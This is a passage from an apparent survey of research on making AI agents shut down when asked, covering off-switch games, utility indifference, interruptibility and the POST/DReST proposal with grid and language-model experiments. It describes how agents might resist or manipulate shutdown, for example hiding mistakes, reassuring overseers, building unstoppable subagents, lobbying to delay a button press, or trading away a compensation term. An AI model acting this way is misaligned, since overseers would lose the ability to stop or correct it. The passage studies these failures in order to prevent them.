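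### When the agent knows things the human doesn't

Even a rational human can stop a good action if she lacks information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has obtained code to delete files from a woman's computer. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows whether the code is in the old or the new format. The four combinations of version and format are equally likely, and running the code has the following values for her.

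| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she decides without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2 on average, so she agrees, and the expected value overall is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run old code without asking and to ask only about new code. This raises the expected value to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 and halves the chance of a stop, from 1/2 to 1/4. The assistant does not ask about old code because she would stop it on version 1.0, where it would have worked.

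Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the human can see only the first digit, the assistant always asks before running code. If the human can see the full version number, the assistant's best plan is to run one type of code without asking, and the expected value rises from 1 to 4/3.

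Communication can have the same effect. If the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is optimal again. But if it can choose from only a limited number of messages, adding one more can turn an assistant that always defers into one that hardly ever does. The agent also has to interpret the human's decision correctly. *Human Control* gives conditions that together ensure that an agent uncertain about human preferences shuts down when it should. These include that the agent knows what the human has observed and that the human doesn't request shutdown when continuing would be better.

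The assistant and the human have the same payoff in these games, so the human benefits when the assistant bypasses her. But Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about. An outside overseer also couldn't easily tell this assistant from one that avoids questions for its own benefit.

### What a request to shut down changes

Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent its shutdown. Thorstad uses the idea of informative stops in his reply. He adds to Thornley's model a step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down before the agent decides what to do about the button. He argues that such a request changes both the agent's beliefs and the histories it compares.

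The agent's beliefs change as they do in the off-switch game. Suppose an agent values continuing at 10 if it doesn't lead to a catastrophe, continuing at −1,000 if it does, and shutting down at 0. The agent initially puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, so continuing is worth about 9. It also believes that people would request a shutdown 90% of the time if a catastrophe were coming and 5% of the time otherwise. After a request, the chance of catastrophe rises to 1.8%, and continuing is worth about −7.9. The agent now prefers to shut down, even if it doesn't mind manipulating the button. Thornley's assumptions can all still hold, in which case his theorem now implies that the agent will try to cause the shutdown.

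The request has this effect only if it is about ten times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when none is. If the request comes at random, the chance of catastrophe stays at 0.1% and the value of continuing stays at about 9. The agent must also care about the catastrophe. If it values only its own task reward, and the catastrophe wouldn't reduce that reward, it can conclude from the request that people are in danger and still have no reason to stop.

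The histories change because they now include the request, and an agent that respects people's preferences would rather comply with it than defy it. How strongly the agent would have to value compliance depends on how much future reward it would lose by complying. If the earlier agent with γ = 0.99 and a hazard of 1% could defy a request with certain success, it would comply only if it valued compliance at more than its continuation value of 50.25. With γ = 0.999, it would have to value compliance at more than 91. A mild preference for compliance would therefore not restrain a patient agent that expects a lot more reward.

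Benavoli and colleagues show that an agent can't be both useful and reliably open to shutdown if its preference about shutting down is independent of what the human has asked for. This supports Thorstad's view that the request has to matter. But to rule out evasion however valuable the task is, they give the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. They add that such a preference is hard to learn from data.

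*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) also ranks deference above task reward, and does the same for keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth and limiting side effects. Nayebi claims that this guarantees the desired behavior in a single round of the game with private information. These designs don't require choosing how much weight to give compliance. But they specify the concern for human instructions directly, so they aren't evidence that ordinary training would produce it.

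Thorstad recognises that his argument depends on agents' concern for human preferences. He says opponents could assume that agents will be badly confused about these preferences or largely indifferent to them, but would have to defend that assumption. That is a fair demand of anyone who predicts catastrophe from Thornley's theorem alone. However, Thorstad doesn't show that trained agents will have enough concern, only that the theorem doesn't rule it out.

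What an agent cares about matters as well as how much it cares. An agent that cares about avoiding catastrophe benefits from being warned. In the example above, its expected value is 9.4 if it receives and follows stop requests and 9.0 if it never receives any, so it has a reason to keep people informed and able to stop it. An agent that only dislikes disobeying has no such reason. It will comply with every request, so a 1% chance of a request at each step is equivalent to any other 1% termination hazard, and preventing all future requests is worth 49.75 to it. It could prevent them without disobeying, by hiding its mistakes or reassuring the overseer. Ruling this out would require the agent to also care about whether people can make an informed decision to stop it.

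Being stopped by a random timer gives an agent no reason to change its beliefs, but a person can still ask the agent to leave the timer alone. The agent may then leave it running if it values complying with the request more than the reward it could gain by disabling the timer.

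## Utility indifference: compensating the agent for being stopped

Being uncertain about what people want gives an agent no reason to leave a random shutdown timer running, but a designer can also change how much the agent values being stopped. Under utility indifference, the agent's utility function assigns each stop the value the agent would have expected from continuing.

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed utility indifference for an AI system whose motives nobody fully understands. In his scenario, a person holds a detonator, ready to destroy the system if it turns against people. If the system values its survival, it will try to take control of the detonator first. But if it counts an explosion as no worse than success, it has no reason to do so, because a plan that ignores the explosives is simpler and less likely to fail.

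### The compensation formula

Let V(on) be the agent's value at the next step if the run continues, V(off) its value there after a stop, and c an extra payment that it receives only after a stop. The agent's expected value at the next step is then

(1 − h)V(on) + h(V(off) + c) = V(on) + h(V(off) + c − V(on))

The hazard drops out if the bracket on the right is zero, which requires

c = V(on) − V(off)

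With this compensation, the expected value is V(on) for every h. The compensation is a term in the utility function that the agent uses to compare its options before any stop, so nobody has to give the agent anything afterward.

For the robot that earns 1 per step with γ = 0.99, V(off) is zero, so the payment equals V(on). The robot's value then satisfies V = 1 + 0.99V, which gives V = 100 whether the hazard is 0, 1% or 50%. It would therefore give up nothing to remove the hazard, whereas without compensation its value at a 1% hazard was 50.25 and it would have given up as much as 49.75.

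Armstrong defines the payment by comparing possible worlds that share the same history up to a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that triggers the explosives. He adjusts the utility of each world where the event happens by subtracting the average utility of those worlds and adding the average utility of the worlds where it doesn't. This makes the two averages equal, and he proves that the agent then makes the same decisions before the event, however likely the event is.

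After the event, the payment is a constant, so it doesn't change how the agent ranks later outcomes. If there were a delay between the measurement and the explosion, the agent could still gain by cutting the wire. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) avoids this problem by also changing the agent's goal. Once somebody presses the shutdown button, the agent pursues a second utility function that rewards shutting down, and V(off) is its value under that function.

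Another way to make the agent ignore a stop would be to make it believe the stop is impossible. *AI indifference through utility manipulation* warns that such an agent would believe impossible things. It would also still prefer to avoid the stop, so it might try to correct its beliefs. Indifference can also cover changes other than a stop. An agent that learns its values from people has a motive to manipulate what they teach it. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) presents an indifferent agent without that motive.

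### Planning as though no stop will come

Compensation can remove the end-of-horizon incentive too. Without it, an agent takes a gain g at the price of a loss L at the next step when g exceeds γ(1 − h)L, because a stop would spare it the loss. With it, a stop credits the agent with the value of continuing, and that value includes the loss. The agent therefore takes the gain only if

g > γL

Once the agent is compensated for being stopped, the hazard no longer matters, even at a known last step, where an uncompensated agent would take any gain. The designer therefore doesn't need a random stopping time.

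But the payment has to reflect the agent's actual situation. If the designer fixes c at 100 in advance, the agent can take the gain at a known last step and still receive the full 100, so the end-of-horizon incentive returns.

Soares and colleagues prove that, before anyone presses the button, their compensated agent acts exactly like an agent that has the normal utility function and believes nobody will press it. This is a drawback when preparing for a stop would be useful. Suppose the robot is carrying a load that will fall and do 500 points of damage if somebody switches the robot off. With a hazard of 1%, the expected damage is 5 points per step, so securing the load for one step is worth losing a point of work. The compensated robot won't secure it, even if its utility function counts the damage, because the damage lowers V(off) by 500 and raises c by 500, and the two changes cancel.

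The agent may also invest in things it will never use. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps and predicts its small world perfectly. Each petrol car is worth 2 points until people press a button to end petrol production and −2 points afterwards, while each electric car is always worth 1 point. If the agent doesn't interfere, people press the button at the end of step 6. A compensated agent that had the option to upgrade its petrol line at step 6 gave up a step's production to do so, although it predicted that people would press the button at the end of that step.

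### Truncation as implicit compensation

Recording a stop as a truncation has the same effect on a learner as paying compensation. Suppose a learner that uses bootstrapping receives a reward r and moves to a state s′, and a fraction h of runs stop at that point. If the software records these stops as terminations, the average target is

r + γ(1 − h)V(s′)

If it records them as truncations, the learner credits V(s′) in both cases, and the average target is

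r + γ[(1 − h)V(s′) + hV(s′)] = r + γV(s′)

This is the compensation formula with V(off) = 0 and c = V(s′). The learner is credited with the continuation value whether or not the run goes on, so it has no reason to avoid the cutoff. It also has no reason to exploit the cutoff. This fits the behavior of the Hopper that Pardo and colleagues trained this way on short runs, which then kept hopping for a million steps.

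The result depends on how the learner estimates value. Some algorithms use raw returns, which are the sum of the rewards received before the data end. If one action leads to a cut after 10 more steps and another leads to a cut after 50, such an algorithm credits the first with 10 points and the second with 50. It therefore treats a truncation as being as bad as a termination, even if the software labels them differently. Many algorithms add up several real rewards and then use an estimate for the rest, so the compensation is only as accurate as the estimate at the cut.

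Errors in the estimate of V(s′) can also cause trouble for a learner that uses one-step targets. The learner uses the same estimate whether the run continues or stops, so an error doesn't by itself favor either outcome. But if every run that reaches a certain state stops there, the learner never observes what would have come next, and no later experience corrects the estimate. If that state is worth 100 and the learner values it at 110, it learns to seek that state out.

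Truncation also weakens stops as a deterrent. In the model of Tennenholtz and colleagues, the agent learns to drive well to avoid being stopped. If the designer records those stops as truncations, the agent loses nothing when the passenger intervenes, so the designer has to penalise bad driving in some other way.

### Learners that ignore interruptions

An operator may also take control temporarily and then let the agent continue. Orseau and Armstrong studied this case in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which *Human Control* classes as a variant of utility indifference for sequences of decisions. Roughly, a learner is safely interruptible if it eventually learns the policy that would be best without interruptions. Such a learner doesn't learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

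Whether a learner has this property depends on which next action it uses in its updates. Suppose a robot can earn 6 points by staying indoors or 10 by working in the yard. Half the time, the operator overrides the robot in the yard and brings it back inside, and it earns nothing. This example ignores discounting.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, values the trip to the yard by the best action available there. That action is worth 10 regardless of what the operator made the robot do, so the robot keeps going out. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, uses the action the robot actually took next. This gives an average of 5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, where nobody interrupts it. Changing Sarsa's update to use the action the robot would have chosen itself removes the effect of the interruptions. Like c, both Q-learning and this version of Sarsa credit the robot with the value of the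 work it would have done.

The software must record the override as a different action. If it instead records that the robot chose to work and then ended up indoors with no reward, Q-learning treats the interruption as part of the environment, and it too values the work at 5. The robot also needs enough uninterrupted visits to learn that the work is worth 10. If a stop is permanent and the software records it as termination, there is no next action to use, so Q-learning values everything after the stop at zero and the survival incentive returns.

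### When the payment is wrong

An agent has a reason to lower its hazard if its payment is too small and to raise it if the payment is too large. The table shows this for the robot with γ = 0.99, a hazard of 1% and a payment the designer fixed in advance. The correct payment is 100.

| Payment c | Value of the run | What the agent would pay for | Most it would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.25 | Removing the hazard | 49.75 |
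| 90 | 95.03 | Removing the hazard | 4.97 |
| 99 | 99.50 | Removing the hazard | 0.50 |
| 100 | 100 | Nothing | 0 |
| 101 | 100.50 | A certain stop after this step | 0.49 |
| 110 | 104.97 | A certain stop after this step | 4.93 |

Compensation that is 10% too small therefore leaves a tenth of the original survival incentive. Soares and colleagues prove both directions for their shutdown button. They add that compensation close to the right value may be enough if the agent would lose a lot of utility by interfering with the button. The less it would lose, the more exact the compensation has to be.

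In Holtman's factory, the agent can spend a tenth of its production on lobbying to hasten or delay the button press. In one version without a compensation term, Holtman varied only the reward for each electric car built after the press. The agent lobbied to delay the press when this reward was 1.5 points and to hasten it when the reward was 2.5. It didn't lobby when the reward was exactly 2, the same as for a petrol car built before the press.

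An initially correct payment can also become wrong. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that wins the lottery and expects to achieve much more by continuing. If the payment is fixed, the agent then has a reason to prevent its shutdown. They therefore let the payment depend on what the agent has done and what it expects. If the agent calculates the payment from the same estimates it uses to choose its actions, an error in V(on) appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. If a separate part of the system calculates the payment, any disagreement between the two estimates acts like an error in c.

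Overcompensating an agent for being shut down may be as dangerous as undercompensating it, because an agent that prefers shutdown but can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm to make people press it. Even so, in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that this avoids some of the dangerous subgoals that other systems would develop, creates trip wires for detecting dangerous capabilities, and can overcome the problem of systems manipulating people into shutting them down.

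### Neglecting the button and managing the news

Even with an exact payment, the agent has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a construction site. It could write the software so that the machines halt safely when somebody presses the button, but it won't if doing so causes even a slight delay. If the machines can't halt, V(off) falls and c rises to compensate, as with the load. The agent would therefore let the button stop working for any gain in its normal work, however small, though it has no wish to disable the button as an end in itself.

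This matters most when the agent creates other agents. If a subagent that ignores shutdown requests takes slightly fewer resources to build than one that obeys them, the compensated agent builds the one that ignores them. That subagent then keeps working after the original agent is stopped.

A separate failure comes from how Soares and colleagues calculate V(on). They use the agent's expected utility given that the button stays unpressed, and the agent can influence when that happens. Suppose it receives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The payment after tails is also based on this 10, so the agent prefers to build the arm.

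The arm ensures that the agent is compensated as though the coin had landed heads, but it doesn't make heads more likely. An agent of this kind could take wild gambles and have itself shut down whenever it loses. It also has an incentive to remove anything that would cause a press after good news. If it knows people will try to shut it down after an event it values highly, it has a reason to change their minds. Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating the expected utility might fix this failure. They consider the agent's neglect of the button harder to fix, because it follows from how compensation works.

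### Routes around the button

Carey shows that it also matters where the system calculates its compensation. Suppose the system is hard-coded to obey a shutdown instruction but can receive one only in a certain state, the button state. If it is shut down there, it receives the value it would have expected from continuing. If that value is 10, the system is indifferent to shutdown once it reaches the button state. But it can still compare going through that state with going around it, so it goes through if the other route is worth 9.9 and avoids it if the other route is worth 10.1.

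Carey points out that a system could realistically gain a little by avoiding the button, since it might find another use for the button's parts or computing resources. In his example, a programming mistake gives the system a faulty reward function 10% of the time, and in half of those cases its action reduces the human's reward by 50. This lowers her expected reward by 2.5, while she can gain at most 2 when all goes well. If avoiding the button state slightly lowers the system's reward, she can stop the faulty version in time and expect a positive reward overall. But if avoiding it slightly raises the system's reward, no instructions she could give would bring her expected reward above zero.

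Truncation has the same weakness. It credits the agent with the value of the state where the cut occurs, so the agent won't resist the cut itself. But if another path is worth slightly more and no operator can stop the agent there, it will learn to take that path.

The designer could instead set the compensation equal to what the system would get by avoiding shutdown. Carey objects that an exactly indifferent system often has no defined choice, since shutting down and carrying on are worth the same to it. If it broke such ties by asking the human, it would have to ask whenever its actions could change the probability of a shutdown, which would leave it little autonomy.

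### Preparing for a stop without influencing it

*Human Control* proves that utility indifference leads to safe shutdown behavior under certain conditions, but only in a weak sense. The agent obeys every shutdown request that people actually make, but it might ignore a request in a situation that its own behavior prevents. The proof also assumes that an indifferent agent leaves people able to recognize when they should stop it, and that they can still shut it down after its first decision. An agent that has already built unstoppable subagents violates the second assumption.

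Causal indifference, a variant Taylor proposed in 2016, addresses the problem of subagents. The agent evaluates each plan in two imagined cases, one in which a shutdown request arrives and one in which it doesn't. The weights on the cases are fixed, so the agent can't improve a plan's score by making a request more or less likely, but it still has to do well in both cases. Securing the falling load would lose the robot a point in the case without a shutdown request but save 500 in the case with one, so the robot would secure it unless the shutdown case had a very small weight. For the same reason, it would avoid building subagents that it couldn't stop.

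Neither design gives the agent a reason to keep people well informed. *Human Control* describes an agent that earns a bonus for manipulating its overseer. The overseer requests a shutdown exactly when she prefers one, unless the agent manipulates her, in which case she may fail to ask. Under both designs, the agent manipulates her for the bonus and then obeys whatever she says. Her expected utility is −1/4, whereas shutting down would have given her 0. The agent is indifferent to whether she requests a shutdown, so it has no reason to avoid making her requests less reliable.

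### A corrected design in simulation

Holtman's design changes how the agent calculates the payment. When the button is pressed, the agent takes the value it could still achieve under its normal rewards and subtracts the value it could achieve under the post-press rewards, calculating both from the current state. Soares and colleagues instead start one step earlier and use the value given that nobody presses the button. In Holtman's factory, the agent knows for certain when the press will come, so the value given no press is undefined. Armstrong had warned in 2010 that such certainty would mean dividing zero by zero. When Holtman's program treated the undefined value as zero, the agent lobbied to delay the press.

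With the new payment, the agent didn't lobby at all, even when one act of lobbying could have moved the press by five steps. Holtman also tested a version of the coin example in which the agent could gamble a step's output of 10 cars to make either 20 or none, and an arm pressed the button if the agent lost. The agent based on the formula of Soares and colleagues gambled even with a 30% chance of winning, whereas Holtman's agent refused at 40% and gambled at 60%. It judged the gamble by the odds alone and ignored the arm. So when the odds were good, it still built an arm that might press its own button, because the arm took no resources to build. Holtman's remedy is to make such devices take a lot of resources to build and let the agent gamble without them.

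Holtman's agent at first neglected what it would need after the button press. It wouldn't sacrifice one car to prevent a breakdown that would later end electric production. Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 points that applies whenever the value achievable after a press would fall below 5. With this penalty, the agent prevented the breakdown and, when it built a second assembly line, chose one that it could stop. But the agent still has no incentive to make a line stoppable if that line makes only petrol engines. The rewards count only finished cars, so such a line doesn't affect the value after a press.

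He also tried giving the agent only 90% of the compensation. That gave the agent enough stake in what happened after the press to build the stoppable line, but it also lobbied a little to delay the press. Partial compensation therefore restores some planning for the stop and some of the survival incentive.

Small side effects could determine whether the agent left the button alone. It did so when pressing or disabling the button reduced car production in that step by 1%, but pressed or disabled it when doing so raised production by 1%. Holtman suggests making interference take more resources, for example by having the agent run only while it receives regular permission messages signed with a secret key. To disable such a button, the agent would have to steal the key or break the encryption.

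While working on a proof that the design was safe, Holtman found another loophole. Because the compensation subtracts the value achievable after a press, the agent can increase it by making that value look lower than it is. In one simulation, the agent built a device that would sabotage electric production only if it detected an agent that had only the post-press rewards. Such an agent existed only in the calculation of the compensation, so the device never reduced real production. The agent then lobbied for an earlier press to collect the larger compensation sooner. A revised calculation closes this loophole. Holtman argues that the resulting agent meets all five requirements set by Soares and colleagues, plus one of his own, provided that it keeps its reward function and that tampering with the button takes resources.

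The agent might change its reward function if it gains enough by doing so. In another simulation, an outsider offered the agent extra petrol cars in return for deleting the compensation term. It refused four cars but accepted six, and then began lobbying to delay the button press. A penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function raised the number of cars needed to 5,006. Holtman warns that a very large penalty could lead the agent to devote extensive resources to guarding against remote dangers, or to give in to anyone who threatened to alter its rewards.

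These results show that an agent that calculates values exactly can avoid some of the failures Soares and colleagues found. A trained system has only estimates, which could easily be wrong by more than the 1% that determined whether Holtman's agent left its button alone.

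## Neutrality about how long the run lasts

Utility indifference works only if the compensation matches what the agent would have gained by continuing. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a design that requires no such match. The agent has preferences between runs of the same length, such as preferring 5 coins to 4, but no preference between runs of different lengths, whatever each yields. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in a run.

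He intends POST as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to align the agent fully and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. He thinks both aims are hard to achieve because they depend on complicated human preferences. For example, avoiding a shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, but avoiding one by satisfying the user doesn't. POST concerns only run lengths, so an agent can satisfy it even with a bad goal, such as caring only about making paperclips.

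### A lack of preference that survives a bonus

Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

An agent can lack a preference between two options because it values them equally, in which case a small bonus added to either one makes the agent prefer it. But an agent can also still lack a preference after one option improves. Thornley describes choosing at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, while always choosing mint with chips over plain mint. He calls this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap. No set of numerical values can represent it, because pistachio would have to equal both kinds of mint, which must themselves have different values.

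The robot with utility indifference had no preference about being stopped when its payment was exactly 100, but at 99 it would give up half a point to remove the hazard. A POST agent that chooses at random between 3 coins in a short run and 3 in a long one still chooses at random if the long run yields 4 coins, or 400. No difference in payoff would make it prefer one run length to another. Thornley's own gap between mint and pistachio is more limited, since raisins in the mint would make him choose pistachio every time.

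This is how the design avoids the limit in Thornley's earlier theorem, under which a useful agent will rarely be indifferent between a short run and a long one. The fact-finding agent in that theorem could be indifferent in at most 6 of 36 such pairs. A POST agent lacks a preference in all 36, and still prefers more facts to fewer among runs of the same length.

Preferential gaps may leave an agent open to exploitation. Somebody could offer it pistachio for its mint with chips, and then plain mint for the pistachio, leaving it worse off than when it started. An agent that foresaw such trades might fill in its missing preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that it could instead make a plan and stick to it, in this case by refusing the plain mint. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past choices affect present ones like this, but Thornley needs only that developers can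 train agents to do it.

### From certain lengths to uncertain ones

Outside simple test environments, an agent's actions usually change the probability of each run length without making any length certain, so Thornley needs to extend POST to gambles. He first argues that a competent POST agent will prefer one gamble to another only if both give some probability to exactly the same run lengths. He derives this from POST and three further consistency conditions.

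Thornley then adds the condition that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. Suppose an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose a customer's free flavor, and the customer has no preference between the flavors on it. The customer wouldn't pay the seller a dollar to make one flavor more likely. Thornley expects ordinary training to teach agents to behave the same way. An agent sent to fetch coffee would waste the user's money if it bribed the barista to hand over one of two identical cups, so training will discourage the bribe.

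Thornley proves from these conditions that the agent is neutral about run length. Suppose two gambles have the same possible run lengths. If the agent likes the first at least as much as the second at every length, and prefers the first at some length, it always chooses the first, however much the probabilities of the lengths differ between the two. The following choice is an example.

| Option | Coins in a short run | Coins in a long run | Chance of a long run | Expected coins |
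|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: do nothing | 2 | 5 | 50% | 3.5 |
| B: pay one coin for a better chance of a long run | 1 | 4 | 90% | 3.7 |

An agent that maximises expected coins chooses B. A neutral agent chooses A, because A yields one coin more whether the run is short or long. It would still choose A if the long run yielded 1,000 coins under A and 999 under B, even though the expected values would then be 501 for A and 899.2 for B. The neutral agent has no incentive to survive, and it won't pay to hasten its own shutdown either.

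Neutrality prevents resistance only if resisting uses up something the agent values. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, because the agent could use the same time, energy or computing power to pursue its goal. One exception is an agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. The agent blocks the button by accident, and developers can guard against this with several independent ways to stop it.

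### Planning without counting the odds

Neutrality alone doesn't settle every choice. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now and nothing at the next step, or nothing now and $3 at the next step. The first option is better if the run ends after this step, and the second is better if it continues. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, under which the agent maximises

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + …

Here u₁ is the reward the agent expects if the run lasts one step, u₂ the reward it expects if the run lasts two, and so on. The weights w are fixed, and training can set them. The actual probabilities of the lengths don't appear in the formula. With equal weights on one and two steps, earning now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

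Thornley compares such an agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do affects their chance of dying at any moment. The agent may know perfectly well that it could change the hazard, but it plans as though the hazard were uncontrollable. This restores the condition under which random stopping works. If the weights match a constant hazard h*, the agent takes a gain g at the price of a loss L at the next step only when

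g > γ(1 − h*)L

The value of h* stays the same even if the agent can change the real hazard or that hazard rises close to 1. A designer who chooses a small h* gets an agent with a small end-of-horizon incentive and no survival incentive.

The agent can also prepare for a stop, unlike one that plans as though no stop will come. If its weights match a 1% hazard, the robot carrying the unstable load would secure it, because the possible damage outweighs the lost point of work.

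A robot can be neutral about how long its run lasts and still take care to avoid accidents. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so that a robot hit by a car does not count as shut down. In his example, a robot is certain to receive the signal at the fifth step. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has an even chance of earning 4 points or being disabled and earning nothing, so it expects 2. If it waits a step for the traffic to clear, it earns 3. Since the run length is the same either way, the robot chooses by expected points and waits.

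### Rewarding variety in run length

Ordinary training favors whichever option earns the most, so developers need a different reward to produce random choice. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested one called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through the same environment many times in a series, and earns less for a run length the more often it has already chosen it. In run number i, a coin of value c earns a reward of

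λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m means that a perfect short run and a perfect long run both earn 1 before the discount.

Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects as much as it can. The first run earns 1. The next earns 0.95 if it has the same length and 1.05 if it has the other. An agent that always chooses the long run therefore earns 1.95 in total. It would earn 2.05 by alternating, but it can't do so reliably, because it can't observe or remember its earlier choices. If it chooses the long run with probability p each time, the chance that both runs have the same length is

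p² + (1 − p)²

This is smallest at p = 1/2, where the agent's expected total is 2.00, the best it can do. Thornley and colleagues prove more generally that, for any series of two or more runs, every optimal policy chooses evenly between the available lengths and collects as much as possible at each.

They measure the two parts of this behavior separately. The measure of neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of run length,

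−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the different lengths. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. The measure of usefulness is the average fraction of the available reward that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

In one of the test environments, a small grid, the run ends after four steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds four more. The best coin the agent can collect is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long run. If an agent chooses each length half the time, and collects the coin worth 3 in its long runs but only a coin worth 1 in its short runs, its neutrality is 1 and its usefulness is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 3/3 = 0.75.

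### Experiments in grids

Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in nine such grids. They used REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts the probability of each action directly, because standard algorithms that learn a value for each action can't learn to choose at random. The DReST agents became useful and neutral, and they didn't need many more runs than agents with an ordinary reward to learn to collect coins effectively. But the agents learned a separate set of action probabilities for each situation, so the experiment couldn't show whether the behavior would carry over to a new grid.

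Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested this with neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained agents for 100 million steps with PPO and with A2C, another common algorithm, then placed them in grids they had never seen. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Algorithm and reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
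| A2C, ordinary reward | 0 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that, to the researchers' surprise, DReST agents were more useful in new grids than agents trained with the ordinary reward, by 11% with PPO and about 17% with A2C. The ordinary-reward agents were more useful in the training grids, but their performance fell further in new ones. The drop was 49% smaller for DReST agents with PPO and 35% smaller with A2C. Choosing at random may have kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

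An agent that always took the short run could score a perfect 1 for usefulness while leaving most of the coins uncollected, so the gain in usefulness doesn't mean that the DReST agents collected 11% or 17% more coins.

### Experiments with language models

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned language models on 2,048 written tasks. In a typical task, the model chooses whether to be shut down earlier or later and whether to deliver better or worse work. DReST rewards it for choosing at random between the best early option and the best late one.

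They then gave the models choices like the one between A and B, which had not appeared in training. In one, a model is writing a speech and has a 40% chance of a long run. The speech will score 4 if the run is short and 9 if it is long. The model can raise the chance of a long run to 70%, but this lowers both scores by one point. Doing so raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, but a neutral model would refuse.

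An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported large effects in two models with about 8 billion parameters each.

| Model | Mean probability of paying, before DReST | After DReST | Prompts on which paying was the likelier answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 | 0.30 | 59% | 1% |
| Llama | 0.42 | 0.23 | 53% | 0% |

In October 2026, however, the researchers reported that the order of the options had partly caused their earlier results with language models. A model that tends to pick the first option can look neutral if refusing comes first. They repeated the experiments with four other models of 8 to 20 billion parameters, varied the order of the options, and let the models reason briefly before answering. They also compared DReST with otherwise identical fine-tuning on an ordinary reward.

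The effect was smaller but did not disappear. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DReST lowered the share of answers that gave something up to influence shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points. In another test, where doing so brought only a small expected benefit, it lowered the share by 17 to 27 points. A fully neutral model would refuse this trade whatever the benefit, so the difference between the two tests suggests that the expected benefit still influences these models.

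The models learned the behavior that DReST directly rewards. In new tasks where they chose the run length, their usefulness was at least 0.99 and their neutrality was between 0.65 and 0.88. The researchers estimated neutrality from only eight answers per prompt, and with that few, a fair coin would score about 0.90 on average. The best of the four models therefore chose almost evenly, but this didn't guarantee that it would refuse to give anything up when the length was uncertain.

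Neutrality requires the agent never to pay, so even occasional payments matter. In the earlier results, Qwen was almost always more likely to refuse than to pay after DReST, but language models usually sample their answers, so they can still give the less likely one. If a model pays 30% of the time and its decisions are independent, it has a 97% chance of paying at least once in ten opportunities. At 5% per opportunity, the chance is still 40%. One success may be enough if the agent can remove the hazard permanently. The experiments are encouraging evidence that training on known run lengths affects choices between uncertain ones, but they don't show that it produces neutrality.

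### Picking a length at random and defending it

In an environment with no uncertainty, a POST agent picks a run length at random and then does whatever is best for that length. A deployed agent might therefore settle on a long run at the start and resist anyone who tries to end it early. It might also choose at random whether to resist a shutdown.

Thornley replies that this could happen only if the agent believed it could make a run length certain. He argues that a competent agent never gives a possible length zero probability, because no later evidence could then change that probability. Suppose resisting lowers the chance of an immediate shutdown from 99% to 1%. Both lengths remain possible whether or not the agent resists, so neutrality applies, and the agent always allows the shutdown if resisting has a downside. The same is true at every later step. An agent that happens to be heading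 for a long run has no reason to protect it, because it still doesn't prefer that run to a shorter one.

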